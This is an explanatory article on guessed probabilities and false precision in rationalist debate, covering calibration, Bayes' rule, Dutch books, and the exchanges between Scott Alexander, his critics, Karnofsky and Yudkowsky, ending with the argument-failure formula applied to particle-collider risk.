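# Guessed probabilities and false precision in rationalist argument

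## What a guessed probability is

A guessed probability is a degree of belief that a person states as a number without basing it on data or a tested model. For example, someone might say "I'd give that start-up a 15% chance of lasting ten years" without having looked up anything about start-ups. Philosophers call the degree of belief itself a credence and write it as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Critics of guessed probabilities and many of their defenders call them made-up numbers.

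The habit is strongest among the rationalists, a community that grew up around a few websites. The main one is LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and whose early readers came for his essays on probability and cognitive bias. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in Berkeley, runs workshops on the same subjects. Another of the websites is Slate Star Codex, a blog that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander started in 2013 and replaced with Astral Codex Ten in 2021. Many rationalists are also effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. GiveWell, a charity evaluator connected to the movement, also publishes numerical estimates of what a donation achieves.

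In these circles people attach a percentage to an opinion in ordinary conversation, where others would say "probably". They also compete at forecasting. Alexander runs a contest with the forecasting site Metaculus, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* he congratulated the previous year's winner, Peter Wildeford, who was a leader at two effective altruist organisations. That contest had drawn 2,975 participants.

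### Frequency and degree of belief

Two questions from MacIver's *Probably enough probability for you*, a primer for beginners, show that the word "probability" is ambiguous. One asks how likely two dice are to total 10 or more. The dice can land in 36 equally likely ways, and six of those total 10 or more, so the answer is one in six. You can check this by rolling a pair a few thousand times and counting. Probability here is a frequency, the share of cases in which the thing happens.

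The other question is how confident you are that more than 67 million people live in the United Kingdom. There is one true count, which either exceeds 67 million or doesn't, and it can't be repeated like a die roll, so all the uncertainty comes from what the person answering doesn't know. MacIver had found an estimate of 67.22 million for mid-2020, wondered how many people had left since because of Brexit and COVID, and settled on 95%, which felt a bit low, whereas 99% felt too high. That figure is a degree of belief based on what MacIver knew, and someone with a more recent census could reasonably hold a different one. It is also only partly a guess. An official estimate suggested the answer was yes, but MacIver chose 95% by feel.

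Theorists who accept only frequencies as probabilities have trouble with events that happen once. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002, revised 2023), Alan Hájek gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once. On the simplest frequency view, its probability of heads is either 0 or 1, however fair the coin, because one toss yields all heads or none. The same problem arises for elections and wars. The mathematician Richard von Mises held that probability makes sense only within an endless series of repeatable trials, and that the phrase "probability of death", said of a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". By that standard, there is nothing for a guessed probability of a one-off event to estimate. But every series anyone has observed is finite, so von Mises seems committed to saying that no probability statement about the real world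 means anything.

Rationalists mostly treat probability as a degree of belief. LessWrong's wiki page *Probability theory* opens by describing the subject as the mathematics of "quantitative degrees of belief". The statistician Bruno de Finetti and others used betting to put a number on a belief. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Your credence, or degree of belief, in the event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, so a price of 30p means a credence of 0.3.

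This definition constrains anyone who names several prices. Suppose you price events A and B at 30p each, where A and B cannot both happen, but "A or B" at only 50p. A dealer can sell you the two single tickets for 60p, buy the combined ticket from you for 50p, and keep 10p whatever happens, because you owe the dealer a pound on the combined ticket whenever you collect one on a single ticket. Philosophers call this a Dutch book and use it to argue that rational credences must obey the rules of probability.

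Obeying the laws of probability doesn't make a belief reasonable. A person could be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, without breaking any of them. Hájek adds that the betting definition assumes there is exactly one fair price. You might refuse the bet, or buy only below 20p and sell only above 45p, and then no single number is your credence. People who have to put a probability on something they have never thought about may well be in that position.

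### Reference classes

The usual way to turn data into a credence is to find a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, and count how often the event happened in it. But every case belongs to many sets. Hájek considers his own chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and each of those groups presumably has its own survival rate. The data alone do not determine which rate applies to him. He also belongs to the class made up of himself, the Eiffel Tower, the southernmost sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach and Mount Everest. Exactly half of that class is under seven feet tall, but that frequency is no guide to his height.

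When an event has no close precedents, the main step in estimating its probability is choosing a reference class, and that choice is a judgement. So when someone in a dispute about guessed probabilities says there is "no data", there are usually plenty of counts, but people disagree about which of them, if any, are relevant.

### Precision, accuracy, calibration and resilience

People who argue over guessed probabilities often confuse four properties. Precision is how finely someone states a number, so 46.6% is more precise than "about half". Accuracy is how close the number is to the truth, which for a single event means close to 1 if the event happens and close to 0 if it doesn't. Calibration is how well a person's probabilities match how often things happen, across many guesses. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they give a 70% chance happen. Resilience is how little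 a probability would change with more evidence.

A guessed probability can be precise without being well calibrated, or the reverse. MacIver found a figure of 46.6% for how often it rains somewhere in the United Kingdom on a given day in 2020. A forecaster who announced an 83.7% chance of rain every morning would have overstated it by about 37 percentage points, despite the precision. One who always said "about half" would have been well calibrated over the year.

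A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. One who says "46.6%" every day is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose that rain follows a rainy day 60% of the time and a dry day 35% of the time (MacIver invented these figures for illustration). A forecaster who looks out of the window and says 60% or 35% accordingly is just as well calibrated over the year, because the two figures average out to about 47%. This forecast is more useful because it changes with the weather.

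Extra digits can even make an estimate worse. In another of MacIver's examples, someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times and gets 4,897 heads, so 48.97% fits those tosses best. Another 10,000 tosses give 5,041 heads, which brings the total to 49.69%. Now 50% fits better than 48.97%, because the two extra digits came from noise in the first 10,000 tosses.

You can't learn much about calibration from one outcome. If you give heads 60% and the coin lands tails, you may have been unlucky. One outcome can prove only a forecast of 0% or 100% wrong. Checking calibration takes many cases, and small probabilities take far more. Someone who claims that each lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning should expect about 50 winners among 50 million tickets. If only one wins, the claimed probability was much too high. Nobody can run that check on a guess about an event that can happen at most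 once.

### Expected value

Credences matter for action because people use them to calculate the expected values of their choices. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The same calculation for one roll of a fair die gives (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6, or 3.5. The average of many rolls settles close to 3.5, though no single roll can give that number.

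You can use a credence to decide whether to take a bet. Suppose you win £9 if an event happens and lose £1 if it doesn't, and your credence in the event is p. The bet's expected value in pounds is 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1, which is positive exactly when p is above 10%. So someone who puts the event at 5% should decline the bet, and someone who puts it at 20% should take it, at least if the stake is small relative to their savings. The same calculation applies to a charity grant or a precaution against a disaster, with lives or money in place of the winnings.

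MacIver justifies the rule by noting that, over many bets, *well-calibrated* probabilities bring the average result close to the average expected value. If p is a guess of unknown calibration, the arithmetic is the same, but nothing guarantees that the two averages will be close.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule determines how far a credence should move when new evidence arrives. Yudkowsky teaches it with a medical problem in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, on the website Read the Sequences. In the problem, 1% of women aged forty who go for routine screening have breast cancer. Mammograms detect 80% of these cancers and wrongly flag 9.6% of the women without breast cancer. The reader has to work out how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer.

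Most doctors answer between 70% and 80%, and only about 15% get it right. The correct answer is easiest to find by counting people. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, and 9.6% of them, about 950, also test positive. So 80 of the about 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, which is 7.8%. When researchers gave doctors the problem as counts like these, 46% solved it.

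In symbols, with P(A | B) standing for the probability of A given that B is true, the rule is:

P(cancer | positive) = P(positive | cancer) × P(cancer) / P(positive)

The numerator is 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008. The denominator is the total probability of a positive result, with or without cancer, which is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99, or about 0.103. Dividing gives 7.8% again. The 1% before the test is the prior probability, and the 7.8% after it is the posterior. The doctors' usual mistake is to replace the prior with the test's 80%, when a positive result should only raise the prior. A positive result is about eight times as likely from a woman with cancer as from a healthy one, so it raises the probability a lot, but the posterior is still low because the prior was only 1%.

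The exercise has become a shared reference in the community. When the organiser of the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) posted the questions online, one reader questioned the wording of an item about a cancer test with an 8% false-positive rate.

The result depends on the prior, which the rule does not supply. For the mammogram, researchers can get it by counting cases in the population. Yudkowsky insists in the Read the Sequences essay that a prior can be wrong: anyone who thinks that 920 women in 10,000 have breast cancer, when 100 do, has made a mistake about the world. That person would take the same positive test to mean a 46% chance of cancer instead of 7.8%. But Yudkowsky answers the question of where priors originally come from with a joke, "Never ask that question."

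The principle of indifference is an old rule for assigning probabilities without evidence. It gives all outcomes equal probability if you have no reason to expect one over another. The result depends on how you list the outcomes. Someone with no idea about tomorrow's weather gets a 50% chance of rain by listing "rain" and "no rain", but a one-third chance by listing "rain", "snow" and "dry".

A person who has counted nothing, and has no agreed reference class or tested model, can still choose a prior, use it in Bayes' rule and an expected-value calculation, and get a figure such as 7.8%. In the mammogram problem, that figure is based on thousands of patients. If it were based on a hunch, it would be falsely precise, meaning that it is stated more exactly, or with more apparent authority, than its basis allows. The person could instead say "maybe 10%", "unlikely" or "I don't know". The rules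 of probability don't determine which of these is best, and rationalists and their critics have argued for years about whether, without data, it is better to state a number, use a word, or do neither.

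## The case for writing down a guess

In 2013 Scott Alexander defended guessed probabilities in the Slate Star Codex essay *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*. The week before, he had been working on numbers for how good different lives are, including a figure of 37% for life in North Korea compared with life in a rich country. He didn't think that figure was objectively correct, but he thought it was useful. He explains why in the essay, though some steps of his argument are stronger than others.

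### Alexander's argument

Alexander opens the essay with a story from a class at the Center for Applied Rationality, told from memory with the details changed. The teacher, Julia, was explaining Bayes' rule and asked the students to suppose that a computer has a 5% chance of breaking down each month. One student objected that their own computer's chance of breaking wasn't 5%. Julia asked for a better number, and the student refused to give one because it would be made up. She replied that even a made-up number is informative, since a 1% chance of a breakdown is very different from a 99% chance. When the student still wasn't convinced, she asked whether a sandwich you buy is probably poisoned or probably not.

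Alexander's first premise is that a sane guess carries information. Suppose the computer's real chance of failing is 20% a month. The guess of 5% then misses by 15 percentage points, while a number drawn at random between 0 and 100 would miss by 34 on average. So the guess is better than having no information, but that is a weak test. A commenter called Ishmael pointed out that the student did have some information, because "not likely" also describes the computer's prospects, though imperfectly, and nothing in the example shows that 5% describes them better.

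Alexander anticipated this. He says in the essay that the serious alternative to a made-up number is ordinary intuition, and his second premise is that intuition can be wrong by enormous factors. In one experiment, people were willing to spend about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. He also mentions people who condemn a war under one party's president and approve of the same war under the other's.

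The people in the bird experiment stated sums of money but didn't multiply a value per bird by the number of birds, so the experiment is evidence for doing the multiplication, not just for stating numbers. If you guess that saving a bird is worth 50p, then 2,000 birds are worth £1,000 and 200,000 birds are worth £100,000. The 50p may be badly wrong, but no positive value per bird makes the two totals equal. Alexander's third premise is that the arithmetic is sound even if you invented the inputs, so a calculation on guesses can come out closer to the truth than a considered opinion.

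Finally, he treats the calculation as a second opinion. A calculation has no common sense, and intuition has trouble with large numbers, so the two tend to go wrong in different places. He says you can still decide by intuition, but suggests looking at the figures first, so that you know, for example, that one choice kills two thousand people and the other gives twenty people the equivalent of a stubbed toe. He wanted someone to apply the quality-adjusted life-year, which health economists use to compare treatments, outside medicine. He expected this to fail, but in a different way from naive opinion, and thought people might learn something from the difference. Paul Crowley, another commenter, summed up the essay by saying that pulling numbers out of your arse and deciding by them is often better than pulling the decision out directly.

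The commenter Douglas Knight noticed that the essay defends two claims. The first half suggests that plugging made-up numbers into a model beats your gut, and the second half only that you should compare the two. The second claim is much easier to accept, but it gives you no rule for when calculation and gut disagree, which is when you wanted help.

Alexander gives two limits himself. Replying to a reader who would have assumed that "0.05" came from a technical manual, he agreed that people should clearly label made-up numbers as such. He also warns about calculations that end in extreme demands, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger tells you that ten billion people will die unless you hand over your savings. You think he is lying, but you can't bring yourself to put the chance that he is telling the truth below one in a million. Multiplying gives an expected 10,000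 deaths if you keep the money. People who rely on intuition easily refuse, and Alexander counts this among the things intuition does better than calculation.

### The mammogram test

Alexander's main example is the mammogram problem, which most doctors get badly wrong. He imagines a doctor who has no internet connection and can't remember how common breast cancer is. He says that if her guess is off by less than a factor of ten, putting it into Bayes' rule will serve her better than trusting her gut.

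You can check this by keeping the test's original error rates and changing only the prevalence:

| Prevalence the doctor assumes | Chance of cancer after a positive test |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.25% | 2% |
| 1% (correct) | 7.8% |
| 4% | 26% |
| 10% | 48% |
| No calculation, many doctors' intuition | about 80% |

He is right, but only barely for the most extreme guesses. The worst guess misses by 40 percentage points, while the doctors' intuitive answer misses by 72. As a ratio, though, guessing a prevalence of 0.1% gives an answer about nine times too low, which is nearly as bad as the doctors' answer, about ten times too high. The low answer could also do more harm, because a woman who hears "0.8%" may skip the follow-up that would have found her cancer.

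The calculation also works backwards. For the answer to be 80%, about 32% of the women who come for routine screening would need to have breast cancer, which no doctor believes. A doctor who has to write down even a rough prevalence is likely to notice that her gut answer can't be right.

But she is guessing only one input to a formula she has good reason to trust. She knows that the woman either has breast cancer or doesn't, how often the test errs in each direction, and that Bayes' rule is the way to combine these facts. With a vague question, you have to guess the formula too. For example, you could estimate the chance that people land on Mars before 2050 by multiplying the chances of a funded programme, a working rocket and a crew that survives the trip, or by counting how often space agencies have met their announced dates. These methods could give very different answers, and you can't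 find out that you chose the wrong one by adjusting its inputs.

More inputs also mean more room for error. The commenter James Goulding worried about people who come up with ten or twenty such numbers and multiply them. If each of ten factors is too high by half, the product is about 58 times too high. He thought an explicit calculation was only worth doing with detailed, reliable statistics. The mammogram case shows that this is too strict, since one guessed input did little damage there, but it gives much less support to a calculation made entirely of guesses.

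### Sensitivity analysis

The first commenter on Slate Star Codex wrote that anyone who makes up numbers has a responsibility to do a sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. This is especially important for decisions because they have thresholds. If your rule is to act when one option scores higher than another, and your made-up numbers give both a 5, even a tiny increase in the first score switches you from not acting to acting.

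The same commenter suggested working backwards and asking which inputs would justify each choice. The example was an extended warranty on a computer. Suppose the warranty costs £60 for a year and a repair costs £300 (these figures are invented). The warranty is worth buying if the chance of a breakdown within the year is above 20%, or about 1.8% a month. Julia's 5% a month comes to 46% over the year, so you should buy it. But if 5% is too high by a factor of three, you shouldn't, and Alexander had allowed for an error of a factor of four. It's easier to say whether the chance is above or below 1.8% than to produce a figure from nothing, and if you can't say, you've learned that a guess can't settle the matter.

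The commenter then argued that even this was wasted effort. The manufacturer knows how often its computers fail and won't sell a warranty that loses money. If the 5% guess were right, it would expect to pay out about £138 on a £60 contract, so the offer is a reason to think the guess is too high. A buyer can turn the warranty down without any numbers. Someone else replied that it might still suit a buyer who would have to borrow at credit-card rates to replace the computer. That is true, but it concerns the buyer's finances and doesn't support the 5% guess.

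Another commenter, jimrandomh, agreed that guesses with a sensitivity analysis are better than guesses alone, but thought that requiring one would put people off using numbers at all, which would be worse. He proposed a milder rule, that people should be wary of a counterintuitive conclusion if it depends on any probability below one in ten thousand. Alexander more or less sided with him. For Alexander, the point was to find out whether the arbitrariness of your number is larger than the error you would expect from intuition. That is the right comparison, but it requires knowing how wrong your intuition usually is, which for unusual questions you also have to guess.

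Sensitivity analysis shows how far the forgetful doctor can rely on her guess. Suppose she is confident that the prevalence lies between 0.25% and 4%. Every prevalence in that range gives a chance of cancer of 26% or less, so she can tell the patient that she probably doesn't have cancer. But if the hospital orders a biopsy when the chance of cancer is above 10%, the doctor will have to look up the prevalence, because the chance passes 10% at a prevalence of about 1.3%, which is inside her range.

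### Probabilities for events that happen once

Alexander returned to the subject in 2024 with *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten. He gives five arguments for assigning probabilities to events that are unrepeatable and hard to model, such as elections, Mars landings and AI catastrophe. Vaden Masrani, a machine learning researcher, and Ben Chugg, a PhD student in statistics, answered the arguments one by one on their podcast *Increments*, in an episode called *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024).

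Masrani and Chugg draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought knowledge grows when people propose explanations and try to refute them. They accept statistics but argue that probability calculations teach us about the world only when they are based on a dataset, a point Masrani sets out in *Probabilities Without Measurements*. Someone who calls a belief a "credence" can use it where data should go and do the same calculations.

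Alexander's first argument is about language. Everyone accepts that "people probably won't land on Mars before 2050", and that reaching Pluto by then is very unlikely and reaching the Andromeda galaxy far less likely still. You can mark these differences by adding adverbs and explaining what they mean, or you can use percentages, which people already know. A space agency might act differently on a 5% chance than on a 25% chance, though a speaker could call both "unlikely". Alexander answers the charge of false precision with studies in which people who often use probabilities were well calibrated.

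His second argument is that a probability isn't meant to tell you how much the speaker knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin you suspect is biased without knowing which way, and for an unknown process whose outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails, although you know a lot about the first and almost nothing about the last. He says ordinary language works the same way. He answers "no" when someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, because of dozens of excellent studies, and "no" when someone asks whether drinking monkey blood does, because nobody has ever suggested it. Anyone who wants to know the reasons for an answer can ask.

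In their show notes, Masrani and Chugg call it insane that 50% should mean both "equally likely" and "I have no effing idea". They also turn Alexander's first argument against him, saying that his usage cripples communication. Both sides have a point. If you have to make one even-money bet on one toss, all three cases are equally good bets, and 50% is all you need to know. But if you could buy ten practice tosses first, you should buy them for the suspect coin and not for the fair one, so the sensible action differs even though the probability is 50% for both. Alexander can reply that you should have asked which case it was, but when someone repeats a number in an article or a spreadsheet, there is usually no one to ask.

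The third argument is that some people are skilled at estimating probabilities. Samotsvety, a forecasting team that wins contests and has paying clients, might put the chance of Joe Biden's impeachment at 17%. The team is well calibrated, and its estimate rises and falls sensibly with the news. An oil trader who relied on the team's forecasts would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander thinks it is natural to call such a number the chance of the event happening. For anyone with a philosophical objection to that, he offers the word "shmrobability" and asks them to treat shmrobabilities exactly like probabilities.

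In their notes, Masrani and Chugg question how good the best forecasters are and distinguish marginal from conditional guarantees. A marginal guarantee holds on average over all cases, and a conditional one holds within each kind of case. Suppose a team gives a 17% chance to each of a hundred events, and 17 of them happen. The forecasts match the overall rate, but if two of the 50 political events happened and 15 of the 50 technological ones did, the team was far too high on politics (4%) and far too low on technology (30%). So a good overall record is weaker support for one particular number than it seems, especially if the question is unlike the ones in the record.

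Masrani goes further in *Probabilities Without Measurements*. He asks what credences about the far future could be tracking if they are supposed to track objective probabilities and there are no measurements from which to derive any. For questions like the impeachment, they can track how often events given the same number have happened, but there is no such record yet for questions about the year 2100.

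He also takes an argument in principle from Popper. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow, so nobody can predict the course of history. Masrani says that this rules out "X has a 10% chance of happening" just as much as "X will happen". That last step is doubtful. You can think your computer is unlikely to break down this month without knowing which part would fail. You can count breakdowns in other computers, though, and Masrani would say that there is nothing to count for the future of humanity. But then his argument depends on the missing counts, and the impossibility of foreseeing discoveries adds little.

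Alexander's fourth argument answers critics who say that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He thinks a probability is the result of reasoning, whether that reasoning took hundreds of hours or two seconds. Reporting that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% is like reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. You learn that a knowledgeable person has reasons, and you can read them.

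Chugg agrees about the order and concludes that you can leave the number out. If you put the risk of a nuclear war at one in ten and an expert says one in fifty, you'll ask each other why and argue about alliances, incentives and weapons, and one of you may change their mind. He thinks a number added at the end of that conversation is irrelevant. This seems too strong, since someone setting a budget for bomb shelters would like to know which of you is closer and by how much. But his complaint is fair for debates in which people exchange numbers and never get to the reasons.

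The last argument is about AI, because some people accept probabilities for elections and rockets but say that AI is too poorly understood for them. Alexander grants that people should hold these numbers more lightly. But he says that if you knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world, your probability should be 50%, and that if this seems absurd, it's because you do know things. For example, you know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI seems more dangerous than a trivial invention. He argues that weighing such facts gives you an estimate, and that you may as well state it.

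The remark about 50% is a mistake, or at least careless wording. A person who knew nothing would have to give 50% each to "AI destroys the world", "AI makes everyone rich and leaves the world standing" and "AI does neither". Exactly one of these must happen, so the total should be 100%, not 150%. This is the weakness in the principle of indifference again. Alexander's main point still holds, because nobody knows nothing about AI, but the starting number comes from judgement about what to compare AI with.

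### The Dutch book argument and its gap

Masrani writes in *The Credence Assumption* that anyone who doubts that beliefs should have numbers will soon hear about Dutch books, the sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose you give both rain and no rain tomorrow a 60% chance. By the betting definition of a credence, you'll pay 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains, and 60p for one that returns £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will win, so you pay £1.20, get £1 back and lose 20p whether or not it rains. If you had given each 40%, a dealer would have bought both tickets from you for 80p, and you would owe £1 on one of them, again losing 20p. You avoid a certain loss only if the two numbers add up to 100%.

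The argument also works without money. You can score each forecast by the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 for what happened and 0 for what didn't, so lower scores are better. Putting 60% on both rain and no rain gives a total of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains, while putting 50% on both gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The second pair is more accurate either way, so there's no reason to hold the first.

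Results like these don't settle the question, though defenders of explicit probabilities often treat them as if they do. There are at least three reasons. First, coherent beliefs can still be unreasonable, so the arguments don't tell you where to get your numbers. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, makes a related point in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (2013). He writes that the theorems show that some probabilistic model fits any reasoning that meets their conditions, but not that a useful one does.

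Second, as Hájek points out, you may not have a single fair price for a ticket. You might, for example, be willing to buy either ticket for up to 40p and sell either for 60p or more. A dealer who sells you both gets at most 80p and owes you £1. A dealer who buys both from you pays at least £1.20 and collects £1. So you can't be Dutch-booked, even though you have no single credence in rain. You will, however, turn down some good bets.

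Defenders also cite Cox's theorem, which Masrani says rests on three assumptions: that a degree of belief is a single real number, that your belief in "not P" depends only on your belief in P, and that your belief in "P and Q" depends only on your belief in Q and your belief in P given Q. If you accept all three, your beliefs have to behave like probabilities. Masrani doesn't accept the first, which he calls the credence assumption, and says that you can't opt out of a real law of nature this way. He quotes Yudkowsky calling the rules of probability "laws, not suggestions", but Yudkowsky also advised against turning gut feelings into numbers in most cases.

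The third reason has the most bearing on made-up numbers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, explains it in *Bayesian Mindset* (2021), although he favors using numbers. Karnofsky writes that the theorems only require you to act as if you had written down probabilities and values and multiplied them. Most people eat roughly the same number of calories every day without counting any, and a good decision-maker might likewise behave as if guided by credences that never appear on paper. So somebody could accept every theorem and still think that writing down a guess makes people's decisions worse, because that depends on how people behave, which a proof can't establish.

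### What the habit is good for

Karnofsky's case for the habit is therefore practical. To turn a feeling into a number, he imagines a betting ticket, like de Finetti's, that pays $100 if an event happens. His example is a ticket on whether anyone will sell fully self-driving cars by 2030. He wouldn't pay $80 for it or sell it for $20, so his credence is between 20% and 80%, and he says 50% wouldn't be too crazy if he had to pick one number. This very wide range comes almost entirely from intuition, and he regards it as a starting point for research.

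He illustrates the use of such guesses with a decision from February 2021, when two friends invited him to meet indoors. He put his chance of catching COVID-19 from the visit at 1 in 2,000. If he caught it, he guessed, he would have a 1 in 500 chance of dying and losing 50 years, a 10% chance of something as bad as losing a year, and a 50% chance of losing about two weeks. The expected loss from catching it is then 36.5 + 36.5 + 7 = 80 days. One two-thousandth of that is just under an hour, so he should go if he'd give up an hour of his life for the pleasure of the visit. Several of these inputs are guesses, but the result is easy to use, and a friend who disagrees can say which number is wrong. If the chance of the lost year were 40%, for example, the expected loss from the visit would rise to about two and a quarter hours, and the visit might still be worth it.

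Karnofsky hopes that writing down probabilities will also make disagreements between people clearer. Politicians who quarrel over a spending bill may disagree about what it will do or about whom they want to help, and listeners often can't tell which. If each side gave probabilities for the effects and said how much it valued them, everyone could see where the two sides disagreed and later check who predicted better. He also says that because of this habit, he almost never rules out a possibility that someone else argues for, and never plans entirely around the outcome he thinks most likely.

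Karnofsky lists serious drawbacks to putting numbers on beliefs. Some good judgements don't translate into predictions, such as a feeling that a person is excellent and deserves support whatever they end up doing, or that an organisation in which one employee has two bosses will go wrong somehow. People who insist on numbers tend to give these judgements too little weight. Another drawback is what he calls modesty probabilities. Someone who thinks an outcome is nearly impossible may still give it 1% or even 10%, more than they really believe, because anything lower would sound overconfident. If somebody then multiplies that 1% by enormous stakes, the result seems to justify dropping everything else. Karnofsky is still enthusiastic about the approach, but he calls it an early-stage idea with little evidence behind it and a thin track record.

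A blogger who writes as The Violet Hour replied to Karnofsky in *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reply accepts most of his points but argues against the idea that people should write down probabilities because perfectly rational agents have them. Those ideal agents already know every way the world could be and only have to work out which one they are in. A poker player who understands the rules and the deck is in a similar position and does well to calculate. Someone who sits down without knowing the rules, what a deck contains, or what a card game is could also assign probabilities to their confused ideas about what is going on and choose the move with the highest expected value, but it would be much more sensible to ask someone how the game works.

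For an imperfect reasoner these two activities compete for time, and The Violet Hour thinks that the habit of naming probabilities pushes people towards the wrong one, because it makes them treat disagreements about which possibilities exist as disagreements about numbers. The post borrows an example from Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk. Someone who has strong evidence that Mars is in the east and nearly as strong evidence that it is in the west should wonder whether Mars moves, instead of subtracting one from the other and concluding that it is slightly more likely to be in the east.

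This objection weakens Karnofsky's hope of clearer disagreements more than it weakens his COVID-19 calculation, where he knew well enough what could happen to him. The Violet Hour's post still recommends more explicit probabilities in the wider world, but fewer among the effective altruists who make grants to protect the long-term future, where the possible outcomes are often unclear so far.

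## Yudkowsky's objection and the particle collider

Yudkowsky taught many rationalists Bayes' rule, but in a 2008 essay, *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, he argued that people usually shouldn't put numbers on their beliefs. His main example is a talk whose speaker estimated the probability that a physics experiment would destroy the world. The speaker's argument is also in print, so readers can check Yudkowsky's objections against it.

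### Catching the ball

Yudkowsky thinks the laws of probability theory govern all uncertain reasoning, but that working out what they require is often too hard for a human being. For example, if a baseball player running for a high ball tried to assign a probability to every patch of grass where it might land, update those probabilities at each glance, and calculate the expected value of every muscle movement, he would drop the ball. His trained reflexes do better without words or numbers.

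The Dutch book argument still applies to the player, so a dealer could take his money if his bets on where the ball will land were inconsistent. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks catching the ball matters more. He compares beliefs to maps, which can agree with each other and still be wrong.

Yudkowsky's rule is "Numbers should come from numbers." If a figure has any numerical basis, he would use it, because people are terrible at statistics and even a thin basis probably beats a vague feeling. He would not put a number on a feeling alone. Someone who turns a hunch into "one in a thousand" may start to believe that such hunches come true about once in a thousand times, though nobody has checked. This is why he generally wrote "maybe", "probably" and "surely" in his essays rather than 40%, 70% and 95%.

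He does grant that translating feelings into numbers can expose contradictions. For example, you might feel that a war starting with a border clash is more likely than a war starting in any way, which can't be true. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and it's easier to notice once you've written down 10% for the first and 5% for the second. But you may still not know which of the two feelings to correct.

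So Yudkowsky is closer to Alexander's 2013 defence of made-up statistics than the titles of their essays suggest. Alexander's forgetful doctor has a decent basis for her one guess. The two writers disagree about questions where everything is a guess. Alexander would still do the calculation as a second opinion, while Yudkowsky worries that it will replace a better judgement.

The baseball player is a favorable example for Yudkowsky, though, because he has caught thousands of balls and found out within seconds each time whether he had misjudged. Nobody has had that kind of practice with rare disasters. Yudkowsky says only that your built-in methods *may* do better than clumsy numbers, and there is little reason to expect them to do better on the question he turns to next.

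### A talk in Oxford

The Large Hadron Collider is a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before physicists switched it on in September 2008, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had published several different arguments that this couldn't happen. Yudkowsky describes a speaker at a conference on global catastrophic risks who said that these arguments might be wrong.

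He says he would have had no objection if the speaker had left it at that. But the speaker gave a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 that the theory, model or calculations were wrong, and at least 1 in 1,000 that the collider would destroy the world if they were wrong. Multiplying the two gives at least 1 in a million. With 6.5 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of at least 6,500 lives, not counting future generations.

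Yudkowsky doesn't name the speaker, but it was almost certainly the philosopher Toby Ord. The programme of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, held in Oxford in July 2008, lists a talk by Rafaela Hillerbrand, Ord and Anders Sandberg about two hours after Yudkowsky's. Ord gave the lecture and discussed the collider in it, according to the university's page for the recording, *Probing the Improbable* (2008). That October the three published a paper with the same title that divides the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation, as Yudkowsky's speaker did.

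The paper doesn't exactly match his account. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg use the two 1-in-1,000 figures in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), but in a made-up example about an unnamed safety report. For the collider they use different figures and stress that these are only illustrative. Ord may have been bolder in the lecture than he and his colleagues were in print.

### The formula for a flawed argument

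Suppose a report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Its authors can't fully allow for the possibility that their own argument is mistaken, so they have really estimated the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound. Write X for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the argument is sound". The probability you want is then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

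In the example, P(X | A) is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, so P(not A) is 1 in 1,000, and that a catastrophe is very unlikely even if the argument fails, so P(X | not A) is also 1 in 1,000. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, which makes the total just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that the report's argument was wrong.

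The second term dominates the total only when the report claims a tiny risk. If the report had said 10%, the same doubts would lower the answer to 9.99%. Once the second term dominates, a still smaller claim makes no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main study of black holes at the collider, spoke at the same conference of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰. Putting his figure into the formula in place of one in a billion still gives a total of one in a million.

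Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a flaw could hide a lower risk as easily as a higher one. But there is almost no room below one in a billion, so practically any other value raises the estimate. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were mistaken and that you should take the report at face value, the estimate would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times what the report claimed.

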